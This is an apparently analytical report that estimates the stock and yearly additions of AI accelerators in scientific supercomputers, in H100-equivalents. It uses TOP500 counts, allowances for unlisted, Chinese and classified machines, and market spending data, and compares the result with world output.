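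Even after checking, it is unclear whether some machines count as scientific supercomputers. The South Korean government bought the GPUs in the NIPA clusters as part of a national plan for AI infrastructure, but a commercial cloud company runs the clusters and TOP500 lists them under "Vendor". No published information shows that they are used mainly for research or forecasting. They hold 6,120 B200s, or about 15,300 H100e.

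Oak Ridge runs Lux for the US Department of Energy, but AMD shares the cost, and only half of Lux's computing time goes to the department's research programme, the Genesis Mission. The facility sells the other half, part of which AMD uses for its own development and testing. Lux has about 10,000 H100e of computing power.

Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud is much smaller, with 464 H200s. According to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, it belongs to the government and serves ministries, universities, start-ups and local IT firms. The main count excludes all these machines, which total about 26,000 H100e and are added separately below.

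TOP500 leaves a few owners unnamed. It lists the owner of one 2026 machine, whose 73,728 cores are equivalent to 512 H200s, only as a "Research Institute". A Japanese machine with 624 A100s has the same label. Both machines are counted under that label because an error would be too small to matter.

### The other 480 machines

The top 19 machines on the June list score a combined 11.75 exaflops, out of 18.74 for all 500. The other 481 include many university clusters with a few hundred GPUs each.

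The core method also works on the lower ranks. Of the 100 machines ranked 101 to 200 in TOP500, 38 are scientific machines with accelerators, 29 are company machines with accelerators, 32 have no GPUs, and the remaining one is Alem.Cloud. The 38 scientific machines hold about 16,000 accelerators, or roughly 15,000 H100e. Typical examples are DeltaAI at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, with 608 GH200s, and the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, with 504 B200s.

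Between ranks 201 and 300, TOP500 lists 39 such machines with about 18,000 accelerators, equivalent to only about 7,000 H100e. Most are A100s or V100s, and a V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, equals about 0.06 H100e. Taiwan's Taiwania 2 has 2,016 V100s but less 8-bit computing power than the 192 H200s in the University of Washington's Tillicum.

The count for the 81 machines ranked 20 to 100 is an estimate based on their combined score of about 4.2 exaflops. It assumes that they resemble ranks 101 to 200, where scientific machines with accelerators account for 38% of the score and have about 28 H100e per petaflop. This gives 45,000 H100e. If the scientific share were 59%, as it is among the first 19 machines, the estimate would be 70,000 H100e. If it were only 25%, because companies own more of this band than of ranks 101 to 200, the estimate would be about 30,000. Companies have been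 buying machines of this size. On the June 2025 list reproduced by Parallel.ru, Nvidia, ExxonMobil and Samsung owned three neighbouring machines just above Venado, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's machine with 2,360 GH200s.

Ranks 301 to 500 add little to the total. Their scores run from 5.1 down to 2.7 petaflops and sum to about 0.7 exaflops. The estimate uses the ratios found for ranks 201 to 300 for these systems.

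| Part of the list | Combined score (petaflops) | Of which scientific machines with accelerators | Accelerators in them | H100e | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–19 | 11,750 | 6,980 | 224,000 | 164,000 | Counted |
| Ranks 20–100 | 4,170 | 1,600 | 48,000 | 45,000 | Estimated |
| Ranks 101–200 | 1,420 | 540 | 16,000 | 15,000 | Counted |
| Ranks 201–300 | 690 | 270 | 18,000 | 7,000 | Counted |
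| Ranks 301–500 | 710 | 280 | 18,000 | 7,000 | Estimated |
| HANGANG (new in November) | 340 | 340 | 8,000 | 8,000 | From node count |
| Total | 19,080 | 10,010 | 332,000 | 246,000 | |

The listed scientific machines hold about 246,000 H100e, within a range of roughly 230,000 to 270,000. The uncertainty comes from ranks 20 to 100. Adding the doubtful machines raises the central figure to 272,000. The weapons laboratories hold about 52,000 of the 246,000, nearly all of it in El Capitan and Tuolumne. The physical chip count is less certain, because a single old machine with thousands of V100s would change it considerably but barely change the H100e total.

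Apart from HANGANG and Lux, the November list has little effect on the stock. TOP500 counted only 27 new machines, a record low. HANGANG and Lux account for 563 petaflops, and the other 25 for about 350. If those 25 have the same proportions as the machines in ranks 101 to 200, they would add about 4,000 H100e to the scientific total, well within its margin of error. One of the 25 belongs to China Telecom's commercial cloud and uses accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX.

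### From a stock to a yearly flow

Grouping accelerators by their machine's year of installation converts the total installed into the number added each year. The installation year is reliable for the twelve largest machines, though it doesn't always match the year a machine first appeared on the list. LineShine's is listed as 2025, but the machine first appeared in June 2026. Frontier's is listed as 2021, but the machine passed one exaflop in 2022.

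The smaller machines can be dated approximately by their chip generation. In ranks 101 to 300, about 16% of the scientific H100e comes from Blackwell chips, which reached scientific machines in 2025 and 2026. Another 68% comes from the H100 generation and the AMD and Intel chips of the same period, and 16% from older chips. The table applies these proportions to all 74,000 H100e in the smaller machines. It spreads the H100 generation evenly from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, and Blackwell evenly from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026.

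| Year installed | Twelve largest machines (H100e) | Other listed scientific machines (H100e, estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 7,000 | 12,000 | 19,000 |
| 2023 | 65,000 | 14,000 | 80,000 |
| 2024 | 63,000 | 14,000 | 77,000 |
| 2025 | 29,000 | 22,000 | 51,000 |
| 2026, to November | 8,000 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Rounding accounts for the small difference in the 2023 row. For 2025, a reasonable range is 40,000 to 65,000 H100e, which allows for the uncertain middle ranks and the rough dating. For 2026, the choice of definition matters more than either of these uncertainties. Including Lux and the NIPA clusters would raise the total from 19,000 to about 45,000, and Eni's HPC7, which counts only in the broad estimate, would add another 13,600.

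One or two machines supplied most of the H100e in 2023 and 2024. Aurora accounted for 54,000 of the 80,000 in 2023, and El Capitan and Tuolumne for 49,000 of the 77,000 in 2024. The average for 2023 to 2025 is about 69,000 a year, or 51,000 without Aurora. The average without Aurora is the right one to compare with Epoch's figures for world output, because Aurora uses Intel chips, which those figures leave out.

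The figures for the early years understate what laboratories bought, because the list includes only machines that are still fast enough to qualify. The entry threshold rises with every edition, so machines drop off while still in use. Frontier is large enough to stay on the list for years, but a university cluster of a hundred A100s bought in 2020 has long since dropped off. This has little effect on the figures for 2024 and 2025, the years that matter for comparison with today's output.

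### Checking against the whole list

The combined score of all 500 machines provides a check on the count that doesn't require sorting owners or dating chips. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the combined score reached 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, up 4.4% from June, and that 291 of the machines had accelerators. Dividing that score by the H100's double-precision peak of 67 teraflops gives about 290,000 H100s. The count for scientific machines, 246,000 H100e, is of the same order, so a gross error such as a missing zero is unlikely.

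The list can contain more than 290,000 accelerators because the 19.57-exaflop total is a sum of measured scores, and no machine reaches its chips' full peak. The large H100-generation machines score about 42 teraflops per chip, and at that rate the total would take about 466,000 H100s. Reaching the same total with older chips would take even more. The scientific machines alone hold an estimated 332,000 accelerators, although they account for only about half of the total score. The rest comes from company machines and from computers without accelerators, such as LineShine.

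The check is more precise when it includes only scientific machines with accelerators. Their 10.0 exaflops, at 42 teraflops per chip, correspond to about 238,000 H100s, within 4% of the 246,000 H100e. The match is this close partly by luck, because the errors for Frontier and Aurora offset each other. Frontier's chips score 35 teraflops each on Linpack, nearly as much as an H100, but count for only 0.19 H100e. Aurora's chips score 16 teraflops each but count for 0.85 H100e.

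The total is even less of a limit when measured in H100e. If Argonne builds Solstice with B300s, the machine will have more H100e than all the scientific machines now on the list combined, but its GPUs' double-precision peak will be less than 1% of the list's current total. Argonne also would not have to submit a Linpack score for it.

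## Scientific machines the list leaves out

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy and chip companies announced supercomputers including Solstice, Equinox and Lux. Argonne is to host the first two, and Lux is at Oak Ridge. Public and company money jointly fund them, so ownership alone isn't enough to decide whether they count as scientific machines.

### Machines that government and industry share

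Lux is the furthest along. TechInformed reported that it was targeted for early 2026 and that Lux and a later Oak Ridge machine would together cost more than $1 billion. Lux entered the TOP500 in November 2026, in 14th place with 220.79 petaflops. OLCF runs it for the department and allocates its time in node-hours. One node-hour is one eight-GPU server running for an hour. Half of the 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the facility sells the rest in blocks of at least 175,000 node-hours per six months.

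The half of Lux that is for sale comes to 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for five customers of the minimum size. The central estimate counts the other half, 5,000 of Lux's 10,000 H100e, as public science. This is a cautious figure, because some buyers may be public bodies.

Equinox is to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, or 23,000 to 25,000 H100e. Nvidia expected it to be available in the first half of 2026. gentic.news reported that it was "being stood up now", but there is no firm evidence that it was running by November. If it used B200s, its GPUs would have a double-precision peak of about 400 petaflops, which would put it near HANGANG, the fastest newcomer on the November list. The newcomers other than HANGANG and Lux scored about 350 petaflops combined, so a complete Equinox is almost certainly not on the list.

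The machine may be missing because Argonne did not submit it, because it uses B300s, which would score very badly, or because it is late, as Lux was. The central estimate is 12,000 H100e, which assumes that the chips arrived in 2026 and that half of the machine's time goes to public science. The partners have not published how they split the time, so that share is taken from Lux. The low estimate is zero, and the high estimate counts the whole machine.

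The same deal gave the department's researchers immediate access to Hopper and Blackwell chips in Oracle's cloud. Because those chips are rented, they don't meet the definition of a scientific machine. Argonne is also installing three smaller Nvidia systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara, for running AI models and training staff, but they are probably too small to matter here.

### What Solstice would do to one year's share

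Solstice is much harder to count. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) gives no delivery date, and it describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" without giving either side's share. There is no sign that the machine was running by late 2026.

The official announcements still specify Blackwell chips for Solstice, but according to a second-hand report from gentic.news, it will use 100,000 GPUs of the newer Rubin generation. In that report, Nvidia's Ian Buck put their combined speed at 5,000 exaflops, five times that of the whole TOP500. He must have been using low-precision figures for both, because the list's combined score is under 20 exaflops in double precision. If the report is right, Solstice would count as about 880,000 H100e instead of roughly 240,000. With Rubin chips,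 it also could not have been finished in 2026, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July.

The table shows how many percentage points Solstice would add to one year's science share. The middle column uses the central estimate of 33 million H100e for 2026 output. The last column assumes Solstice arrives a year later, when output has grown another 2.5 times.

| Treatment of Solstice | H100e counted | Points added, 2026 output | Points added, output 2.5 times larger |
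|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackwell, half its time | 120,000 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Blackwell, whole machine | 240,000 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Rubin, whole machine | 880,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The listed scientific machines installed in 2026 make up about 0.06% of that year's output. Counting Solstice in full would multiply that share by about 13 if it uses Blackwell chips, or by nearly 50 if it uses Rubin chips. No other decision about a single machine would change the share nearly as much. Every estimate below, including the high one, leaves Solstice out because nothing indicates that its chips shipped in 2025 or 2026.

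### Owners who do not submit

Many ordinary scientific machines are fast enough for the TOP500 but don't appear on it. Entry is voluntary, and running the test takes up computing time. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois boycott the list. The NCSA example is out of date or too sweeping, because the centre's DeltaAI is on the June 2026 list.

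Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is a better example of what the count can miss. The US National Science Foundation paid for it, and it opened to early users on 17 November 2026, the day after the latest list came out (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The centre planned it with about 4,000 Blackwells, or roughly 10,000 H100e, which would make it as large as Switzerland's Alps. Horizon could be one of the smaller newcomers on the November list, but the listed total of 246,000 H100e excludes those, so adding Horizon does not double-count it. The total also excludes 2,800 H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0, whose entry covers only part of the machine.

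These two known omissions come to 13,000 H100e, which is the low estimate. Estimating the unknown ones starts with the number of new scientific machines that reach the list. The November 2025 edition had 45 new machines, and by The Next Platform's count about a quarter had no accelerators, leaving 34 with them. About 57% of the accelerated machines ranked 101 to 200 on the June 2026 list are scientific. If the same share applies to the 34, then 19 new scientific machines joined the list in half a year, or roughly 40 a year.

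At about the same time, NVIDIA announced that its chips were going into more than 80 new science systems worldwide. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because NVIDIA's count includes machines that will not run until 2027 and the company has an incentive to count generously. Still, a two-to-one gap is hard to explain by future machines alone. The central estimate assumes one unlisted accelerator for every two in the smaller listed scientific machines, which hold 74,000 H100e. This gives 37,000 H100e, including Horizon and the missing part of ABCI. The high estimate assumes one unlisted accelerator for every listed one.

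Nvidia's European plans suggest that the high figure is plausible. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, puts the new machines at 800 exaflops of AI computing. Buck's figure for Solstice equals 50 petaflops per Rubin chip, nearly three times the chip's 8-bit speed. If Nvidia used the same generous measure in Europe, 800 exaflops would be about 140,000 H100e. It is unclear how many of the 35 machines belong to companies and how many were running by the end of 2026, so the estimates here do not use this total directly.

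### Clusters too small to qualify

The last machine on the November 2026 list scored 2.857 petaflops, 7.3% more than the last machine six months earlier (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Chips of the H100 generation score about 42 teraflops each in large machines, so a cluster needs about 68 H100s to qualify, or nine of the usual eight-GPU servers. It needs about 160 of the older A100s at the per-chip rate Italy's Leonardo achieves. Many universities own substantial clusters that are too small to qualify.

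Systems built from the newest AI chips need far more AI computing power to reach the threshold. A B300 peaks at only 1.3 teraflops in double precision, so a system would need about 2,200 of them to qualify on its GPUs alone, although the servers' CPUs would help a little. Those 2,200 chips equal 5,500 H100e. A university could therefore own more AI computing power than the UK's Isambard-AI phase 2 and still not make the list. As campuses replace their A100s with chips like this, the TOP500 will miss more of what they own.

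No worldwide inventory of campus GPUs exists, so the size of this group has to be extrapolated. Scores near the bottom of the June list fall smoothly, from 5.1 petaflops at rank 300 to 2.7 at rank 500, roughly in proportion to 1/rank^1.25. This power law predicts a combined 736 petaflops for ranks 301 to 500, and the actual total is about 710.

If the same curve continues below the list, it reaches 0.34 petaflops, the score of a single server with eight H100s, at about rank 2,650. The machines between rank 500 and that point would total about 1,840 petaflops. At ranks 201 to 300, scientific machines with accelerators account for 39% of the total score and have about 26 H100e per petaflop. Applying both ratios to the 1,840 petaflops gives 19,000 H100e in scientific machines below the list.

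This is the low estimate, because the curve describes only machines whose owners take part. The central estimate of 28,000 is half again as high, the same correction as for the larger unlisted machines. Spread over the world's 1,000 leading research universities, that is 28 H100e each, or three to four servers of H100s. A few dozen rich universities have much more and hundreds have less, so the average seems believable, if perhaps a little low. The high estimate of 60,000 allows for campuses that have bought chips with poor double-precision performance, which an extrapolation from Linpack scores would miss.

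These figures leave out the gaming and workstation cards in many research groups' desktop computers. Those cards do a good deal of science, but Epoch AI's world total also leaves them out, so adding them only here would inflate the science share.

### Weather and climate centres

Weather centres own some of the best-known scientific computers but few accelerators. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its main forecasts on a machine in Bologna that entered service in 2022. It consists almost entirely of AMD CPUs, with a small group of GPU servers. The US National Weather Service runs its forecasts on two identical machines, Dogwood and Cactus, that have no accelerators. Since 2025, the UK Met Office has used a machine hosted by Microsoft, also built on AMD CPUs. The Japan Meteorological Agency uses Fujitsu machines without accelerators, one of which has the same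 processor as Fugaku.

Weather services tend to forecast on ordinary processors, mostly because their software is old. A forecasting model can contain a million lines of code or more, written over decades for those processors, and a centre that has to deliver a forecast several times a day is wary of rewriting it. Switzerland's weather service rewrote its model early and now forecasts on GPUs, but those belong to the Alps supercomputer, which is already in the listed count. China's weather service publishes too little for its accelerators to be counted, but the estimate for Chinese machines below includes them.

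AI forecasting has changed this less than one might expect. Training a weather model takes hundreds of GPUs for weeks, and ECMWF can do it on shared European machines such as Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. Running a trained model takes little computing. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. Even a centre that runs dozens of slightly different forecasts to measure uncertainty needs only a modest number of chips.

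The central estimate for accelerators that weather and climate centres own but the list misses is 2,000 H100e, with a range of 1,000 to 5,000. These figures are judgements, not counts, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change the total much in 8-bit units. A set-aside based only on accelerators would give little weight to weather centres, even though their forecasts are among the most useful things that public supercomputers produce.

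### China

China had more than 200 systems on the TOP500 in 2019. On the November 2026 list it ranks seventh with 18, while the United States has 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The count fell because most Chinese institutions stopped submitting their computers, not because they scrapped them. LineShine's appearance in June 2026 was an exception.

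The unsubmitted machines that most interest supercomputing specialists, China's OceanLight and Tianhe-3, would add little to the total. Researchers outside China have believed since 2021 that both are faster than one exaflop. Both use Chinese chips that Epoch AI does not track. OceanLight's processors combine control and arithmetic on one chip, with no separate accelerators, while Tianhe-3 has Chinese-designed arithmetic units. If these chips handle 16-bit numbers four times as fast as 64-bit ones and gain nothing further at 8 bits, each exaflop of 64-bit peak performance is worth only about 2,000 H100e. Even a two-exaflop machine would then add less than Isambard-AI phase 2 does.

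LineShine has no accelerators, so it adds nothing to the count. 翁 attributes its design to US export controls, which kept the Shenzhen centre from buying American GPUs.

Nvidia and Huawei chips in Chinese universities and state laboratories probably matter more. China held between 1.3 and 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and bought about 1 million of that through official channels. Listed scientific machines held roughly 1% of all accelerators sold worldwide by then. If China's unlisted scientific machines hold the same share of its accelerators, they have between 13,000 and 26,000 H100e, with a central estimate of 20,000.

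The proportion could easily be different. The Chinese state pays for a larger share of the country's computing than most governments do, which would raise it, and a chip shortage might mean that companies get chips before universities, which would lower it. The low estimate of 5,000 is half a percent of the official stock alone, and the high estimate of about 80,000 is 3% of the larger total. No other group has such a wide range, and only better data from inside China would narrow it.

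### Classified machines

US weapons laboratories keep their calculations secret but usually publish the size of their computers, so secrecy leaves fewer machines off the list than one might expect. El Capitan, Tuolumne, Venado and the smaller weapons machines on the list together have 52,000 H100e.

Lynx, which went into service at Lawrence Livermore in June 2026, is less well documented. ServerNews' *В США заработал суперкомпьютер Lynx с интерконнектом Cornelis Omni-Path CN5000* (2026) gives 952 nodes and notes that the full specification is not public. The nodes are two models of general-purpose Dell server, neither of which holds more than two large GPUs. Lynx could therefore have at most about 1,900 of them, and it more likely has very few.

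Other nuclear powers disclose less. The central estimate adds 5,000 H100e worldwide, a tenth of what the listed weapons machines hold. The high estimate adds 26,000, about half of what they hold, and the low estimate adds none. Intelligence agencies also run large computers, but the definition of a scientific machine excludes them because breaking codes and sifting intercepted messages are neither research nor forecasting.

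### The additions

Converting these stocks into yearly flows requires assigning dates to machines with no recorded purchase date. For small clusters and unsubmitted machines, the calculation uses the same yearly shares as the smaller listed machines, which received 30% of their H100e in 2025 and 15% in 2026. It counts all of Horizon, Lux and Equinox in 2026 and the missing part of ABCI in 2024. It spreads the Chinese and classified machines evenly over 2023 to 2026, which is crude, but there is no better information.

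Each cell gives the low, central and high addition in thousands of H100e.

| Group | Stock, late 2026 | Flow, 2025 | Flow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux and Equinox | 5 / 17 / 34 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 17 / 34 |
| Unsubmitted machines outside China | 13 / 37 / 74 | 0 / 7 / 18 | 10 / 14 / 19 |
| Clusters below the threshold | 19 / 28 / 60 | 6 / 8 / 18 | 3 / 4 / 9 |
| Weather and climate centres | 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
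| China | 5 / 20 / 80 | 1 / 5 / 20 | 1 / 5 / 20 |
| Classified | 0 / 5 / 26 | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 7 |
| Total | 43 / 109 / 279 | 7 / 22 / 65 | 19 / 42 / 91 |

The central additions raise the stock in scientific machines from the listed 246,000 H100e to 355,000, the 2025 flow from 51,000 to 73,000, and the 2026 flow from 19,000 to 61,000. These totals still exclude South Korea's NIPA clusters and Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud, which together have about 16,000 H100e.

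The high totals assume that every group is at the top of its range at once. This is unlikely, because the sources of error in China are largely unrelated to those on American campuses. The listed count is least reliable for the 2026 flow. Lux, Equinox and Horizon account for 27,000 of the 42,000 H100e in the central estimate of that year's addition, which is more than all the listed scientific machines installed that year. The figure for Equinox depends on assumptions about its delivery and how its time is split.

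## Estimating the share from spending

The machine count, with its additions, gives a total of about 73,000 H100e in scientific machines in 2025, but almost a third of that is an allowance for computers that no public list covers. Market analysts try to record spending on those computers by surveying buyers and adding up vendors' sales, so their figures include clusters too small or too private for the TOP500. However, they define markets for people who sell computers, and none of these markets matches the definition of a scientific machine.

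### What Hyperion Research counts

The best-known spending figures for supercomputing come from Hyperion Research, an analyst firm. Its *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide spending on HPC and AI at over $70 billion in 2025, up 16.9% in a year. Just under $30 billion of this went on servers that buyers installed on their own premises. Supercomputers costing $10–150 million each were the largest class of server, at $9.5 billion. The rest of the $70 billion went on storage, software, maintenance and rented cloud machines. insideHPC's *Hyperion* (2025) gives cloud spending of close to $9 billion for 2024, and applying Hyperion Research's growth rate of 29.7% gives about $11.7 billion for 2025.

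The title of Hyperion's slide on server sales refers to 2025, but the caption refers to 2026. The caption must be a mistake, because Hyperion presented the slide in May 2026, when more than half the year's sales were still to come. *SC24 HPC/AI Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) also forecast server sales of $29.6 billion in 2025 and $33.7 billion in 2026. Applying Hyperion's growth rate of 15.0% to the $25.4 billion it projected for 2024 gives $29.2 billion. The calculations below use $29.4 billion.

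Hyperion's market is much wider than science. It covers servers that scientists, engineers and analysts use for demanding calculations, and insideHPC's *Hyperion Research Announces a 36.7% Increase in the HPC/AI Market Size* (2024) lists financial analysis, animation and server-based gaming among the uses. The market excludes machines that cloud companies buy to rent to others, and therefore most of the AI industry.

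The 36.7% in that title comes from a change of definition. Hyperion previously counted only sales by traditional supercomputer vendors. In August 2024 it added AI servers from companies such as Nvidia, Supermicro and Cerebras, which often sell to large businesses with no history of supercomputing. This raised its estimate of the 2023 server market from $15.0 billion to $20.6 billion. Hyperion still presented the change as new in an April 2025 *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025), so it is easy to misdate by a year.

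Combining the old and new figures overstates growth. Going from the old $15.0 billion for 2023 to the new $25.4 billion for 2024 gives a rise of 69%, but the like-for-like rise was about 23%. The estimate of total spending in 2023 has also risen, from $37.2 billion in April 2024 (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024, *Market Update*) to $43.1 billion that November, and the growth rate that Hyperion published in April 2025 implies $48.6 billion. The definition of "supercomputer" changed too, from any system over $500,000 to one costing at least $10 million.

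### The wider market

Intersect360 Research, a rival firm, gives a similar size for the market outside the hyperscalers and cloud companies. Its *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) puts the AI infrastructure market at more than $300 billion in 2025, of which $71.6 billion was "enterprise AI", a category that includes HPC. For 2024, Intersect360 Research (2025) estimated a total of $193 billion, of which hyperscalers spent $121 billion.

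Intersect360 doesn't try to separate scientific simulation from AI. Snell (2025), who runs the firm, writes in *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025* that too little HPC exists without AI to be worth tracking. In his survey of companies in the US and Europe, 338 of the 393 with an HPC or AI budget had both.

The two firms disagree about 2025. Snell expected the market for HPC and enterprise AI to shrink by 4.5% that year, with server sales flat, because the US had cut academic grants and some national agencies' budgets. Hyperion later reported 15% growth in servers. Hyperion's figure deserves more weight for the market as a whole because it came after the year had ended, while Snell's was a forecast. Snell could still be right about universities if companies supplied the growth.

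The International Data Corporation (IDC) is the usual source for the whole server market. *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports revenue of $444.1 billion in 2025. Hyperion's $29.4 billion is 6.6% of that. By October 2026 IDC had revised its figure to $453.5 billion (*Servers Market Insights*, 2026), which barely changes the share.

That 6.6% is a poor guide to the science share, because both figures behind it include servers without accelerators, and Hyperion's also includes industry. Fixing this requires a world total for accelerated servers, which can be estimated from IDC's quarterly reports. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts GPU server revenue at $68.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 24.8% from a year earlier, which implies $55.2 billion in the first quarter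 of 2025. The same calculation with the second-quarter figures in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives $68.2 billion for the second quarter of 2025.

GPU servers brought in more than half of total server revenue in each of the last two quarters of 2025, or at least $119 billion over the two quarters. GPU server revenue for the full year was therefore at least $242 billion. Servers built around other accelerators, such as TPUs, brought in another $16 billion in the first half alone.

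A second IDC figure is consistent with this. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) puts AI infrastructure spending at $318 billion for the year, with servers making up almost 98% of it in the last quarter. Applying that share to the whole year gives about $310 billion of AI servers, the figure used below. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) gives a total of $337 billion, so three firms that gather their data separately agree to within about 10%.

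### From 6.6% to an accelerator share

The estimate must first exclude industry's spending. Hyperion reports that in 2025 five sectors spent more than $2 billion each on servers and two spent more than $4 billion. Government laboratories and universities are probably the top two, because they ranked first and second in 2016, when they spent over $2.0 billion and $1.9 billion, according to TOP500's *HPC Market Hits Record Revenues in 2016*.

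The central estimate assigns $4.5 billion to each of the two sectors and adds $2 billion for weather services and defence research machines, for a total of $11 billion, or 37% of Hyperion's figure for server spending. The low estimate is $6 billion, which allows for the possibility that an industrial sector has overtaken one of the two, and the high estimate is $14 billion. Excluding industry lowers the ratio from 6.6% to 2.5%.

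Spending on servers without accelerators must be subtracted from both sides of the comparison. Snell found that 32% of the nodes (individual servers) at HPC sites had accelerators, and he expected 45% within two years. Accelerated nodes account for a much larger share of spending because they cost more. By IDC's figures, the average GPU server sold for about $118,600 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly 12 times the average of about $9,800 for a non-accelerated server.

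The ratio in scientific computing is probably smaller, since a simulation node without GPUs has more memory and faster processors than an ordinary office server. If an accelerated node costs six times as much as one without GPUs, the 32% of nodes with accelerators account for 74% of spending. A ratio of three gives 59%, and IDC's ratio of 12 gives 85%. The central estimate is 75%, which leaves $8.3 billion.

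The same step reduces the world total from $444 billion to $310 billion. The two reductions nearly cancel, so the ratio rises only slightly, to 2.7%.

A server's price covers processors, memory, networking and the vendor's profit as well as accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that buyers worldwide spent $196 billion on accelerators, which is 63% of the $310 billion. The share is probably smaller for scientific machines. Snell found that HPC sites most often put four GPUs in a node, whereas AI companies usually buy eight-GPU servers or racks of 72, which spread the cost of the other parts over more chips. The central estimate of 55% for scientific machines gives $4.5 billion of accelerators, or 2.3% of the world's spending on them.

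The last correction is for price, because scientific buyers paid more than average for the same computing power. Dividing $196 billion by 2025's output of 13 million H100e gives an average price of about $15,000 per H100e. About 85% of the computing power that listed scientific machines added in 2025 came from the H100 generation, at roughly $26,000 per H100e, and 15% came from Blackwell, at about $15,000. Scientific buyers therefore paid an average of about $24,000 per H100e.

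The world average price per H100e is lower because companies switched to Blackwell sooner and Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to cost. At $24,000 each, $4.5 billion buys about 189,000 H100e, or 1.5% of world output.

| Step | Science side | World side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion's servers against all servers | $29.4 billion | $444 billion | 6.6% |
| Remove industry | $11 billion | $444 billion | 2.5% |
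| Remove servers without accelerators | $8.3 billion | $310 billion | 2.7% |
| Keep only the accelerators | $4.5 billion | $196 billion | 2.3% |
| Convert to computing power | 0.19 million H100e | 13 million H100e | 1.5% |

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others at their central values. Both tables were calculated for this reference.

| Assumption | Low case | Central | High case | Science share |
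|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending on HPC servers | $6 billion | $11 billion | $14 billion | 0.8–1.9% |
| Part spent on accelerated servers | 60% | 75% | 85% | 1.2–1.6% |
| Part of the server price that pays for accelerators | 45% | 55% | 65% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Price per H100e | $26,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 | 1.3–1.9% |

The share is 0.5% with every assumption at its low value and 3.3% with every assumption at its high value. The assumption about public-sector spending affects the share most and has the weakest evidence. The price per H100e could be as low as $18,000 if laboratories bought many more Blackwells than the TOP500 shows, or more of AMD's MI300A, which costs under $8,000 per H100e.

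A broad estimate, which adds industrial research machines, can use the same data. It excludes sales by Hyperion's non-traditional suppliers, which mostly sell AI servers to businesses. *HPC/AI Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) puts these sales at $7.5 billion for 2024. Hyperion expected them to reach $13.6 billion by 2028, which implies about $8.7 billion for 2025 if growth is steady. Applying the same steps to the remaining $20.7 billion gives 2.7% of world output. This is an upper limit, because the traditional vendors' figures still include sales to banks, animation studios and other buyers who do no research.

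### Why spending gives more than the count

The central spending estimate, 189,000 H100e, is 2.6 times the 73,000 from the machine count. If the machine count were right and the other steps unchanged, public bodies would have spent only about $4.2 billion on HPC servers in 2025. Government laboratories and universities alone spent $3.9 billion in 2016, under Hyperion's narrower definition, and the market has grown a great deal since. It is hard to believe that their spending has barely grown in nine years, so the machine count is probably too low.

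The spending estimate may also be too high. Hyperion classifies sales by buyer rather than by use, so a server that a university hospital buys to analyse patient records could count as academic. The price of a very large machine also includes a special network, cooling and years of engineering work. If vendors book these as server revenue, accelerators could account for less than 45% of it. If Snell was right that grant cuts hit American universities in 2025, public spending was more likely below $11 billion than above it.

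The two methods can also give different results because of timing. Hyperion tracks the largest systems by acceptance, the point at which the customer agrees that a machine works, and notes that many acceptances have been late. A machine installed in 2024 and accepted in 2025 would raise the 2025 spending figure but not the 2025 count.

None of these reasons is enough to show which method is more accurate. The spending estimate falls as low as the count's 0.56% only if almost every assumption is near its low value.

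### What the vendors disclose

Figures for sales to laboratories would be better evidence than surveys, but vendors don't publish them separately. Nvidia, for example, counts scientific buyers in the same half of its data-centre revenue as neoclouds, AI developers and ordinary companies.

Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category is far too large to stand in for scientific computing. It made up about 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly 1.3 million H100e if sovereign buyers got the same mix of chips as everyone else. All the scientific machines counted for 2025 would equal less than 6% of that. The category also leaves out American laboratories such as Argonne and Oak Ridge.

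Analysts who use the term define it differently. Snell defines a national sovereign AI data centre as one that a government owns or controls and that focuses on AI. His two examples are G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and Japan's ABCI, a research machine included in the count above. Intersect360 calls the segment small but expects it to grow faster than any other. IDC reports sovereign programmes in more than 40 countries but doesn't give their revenue.

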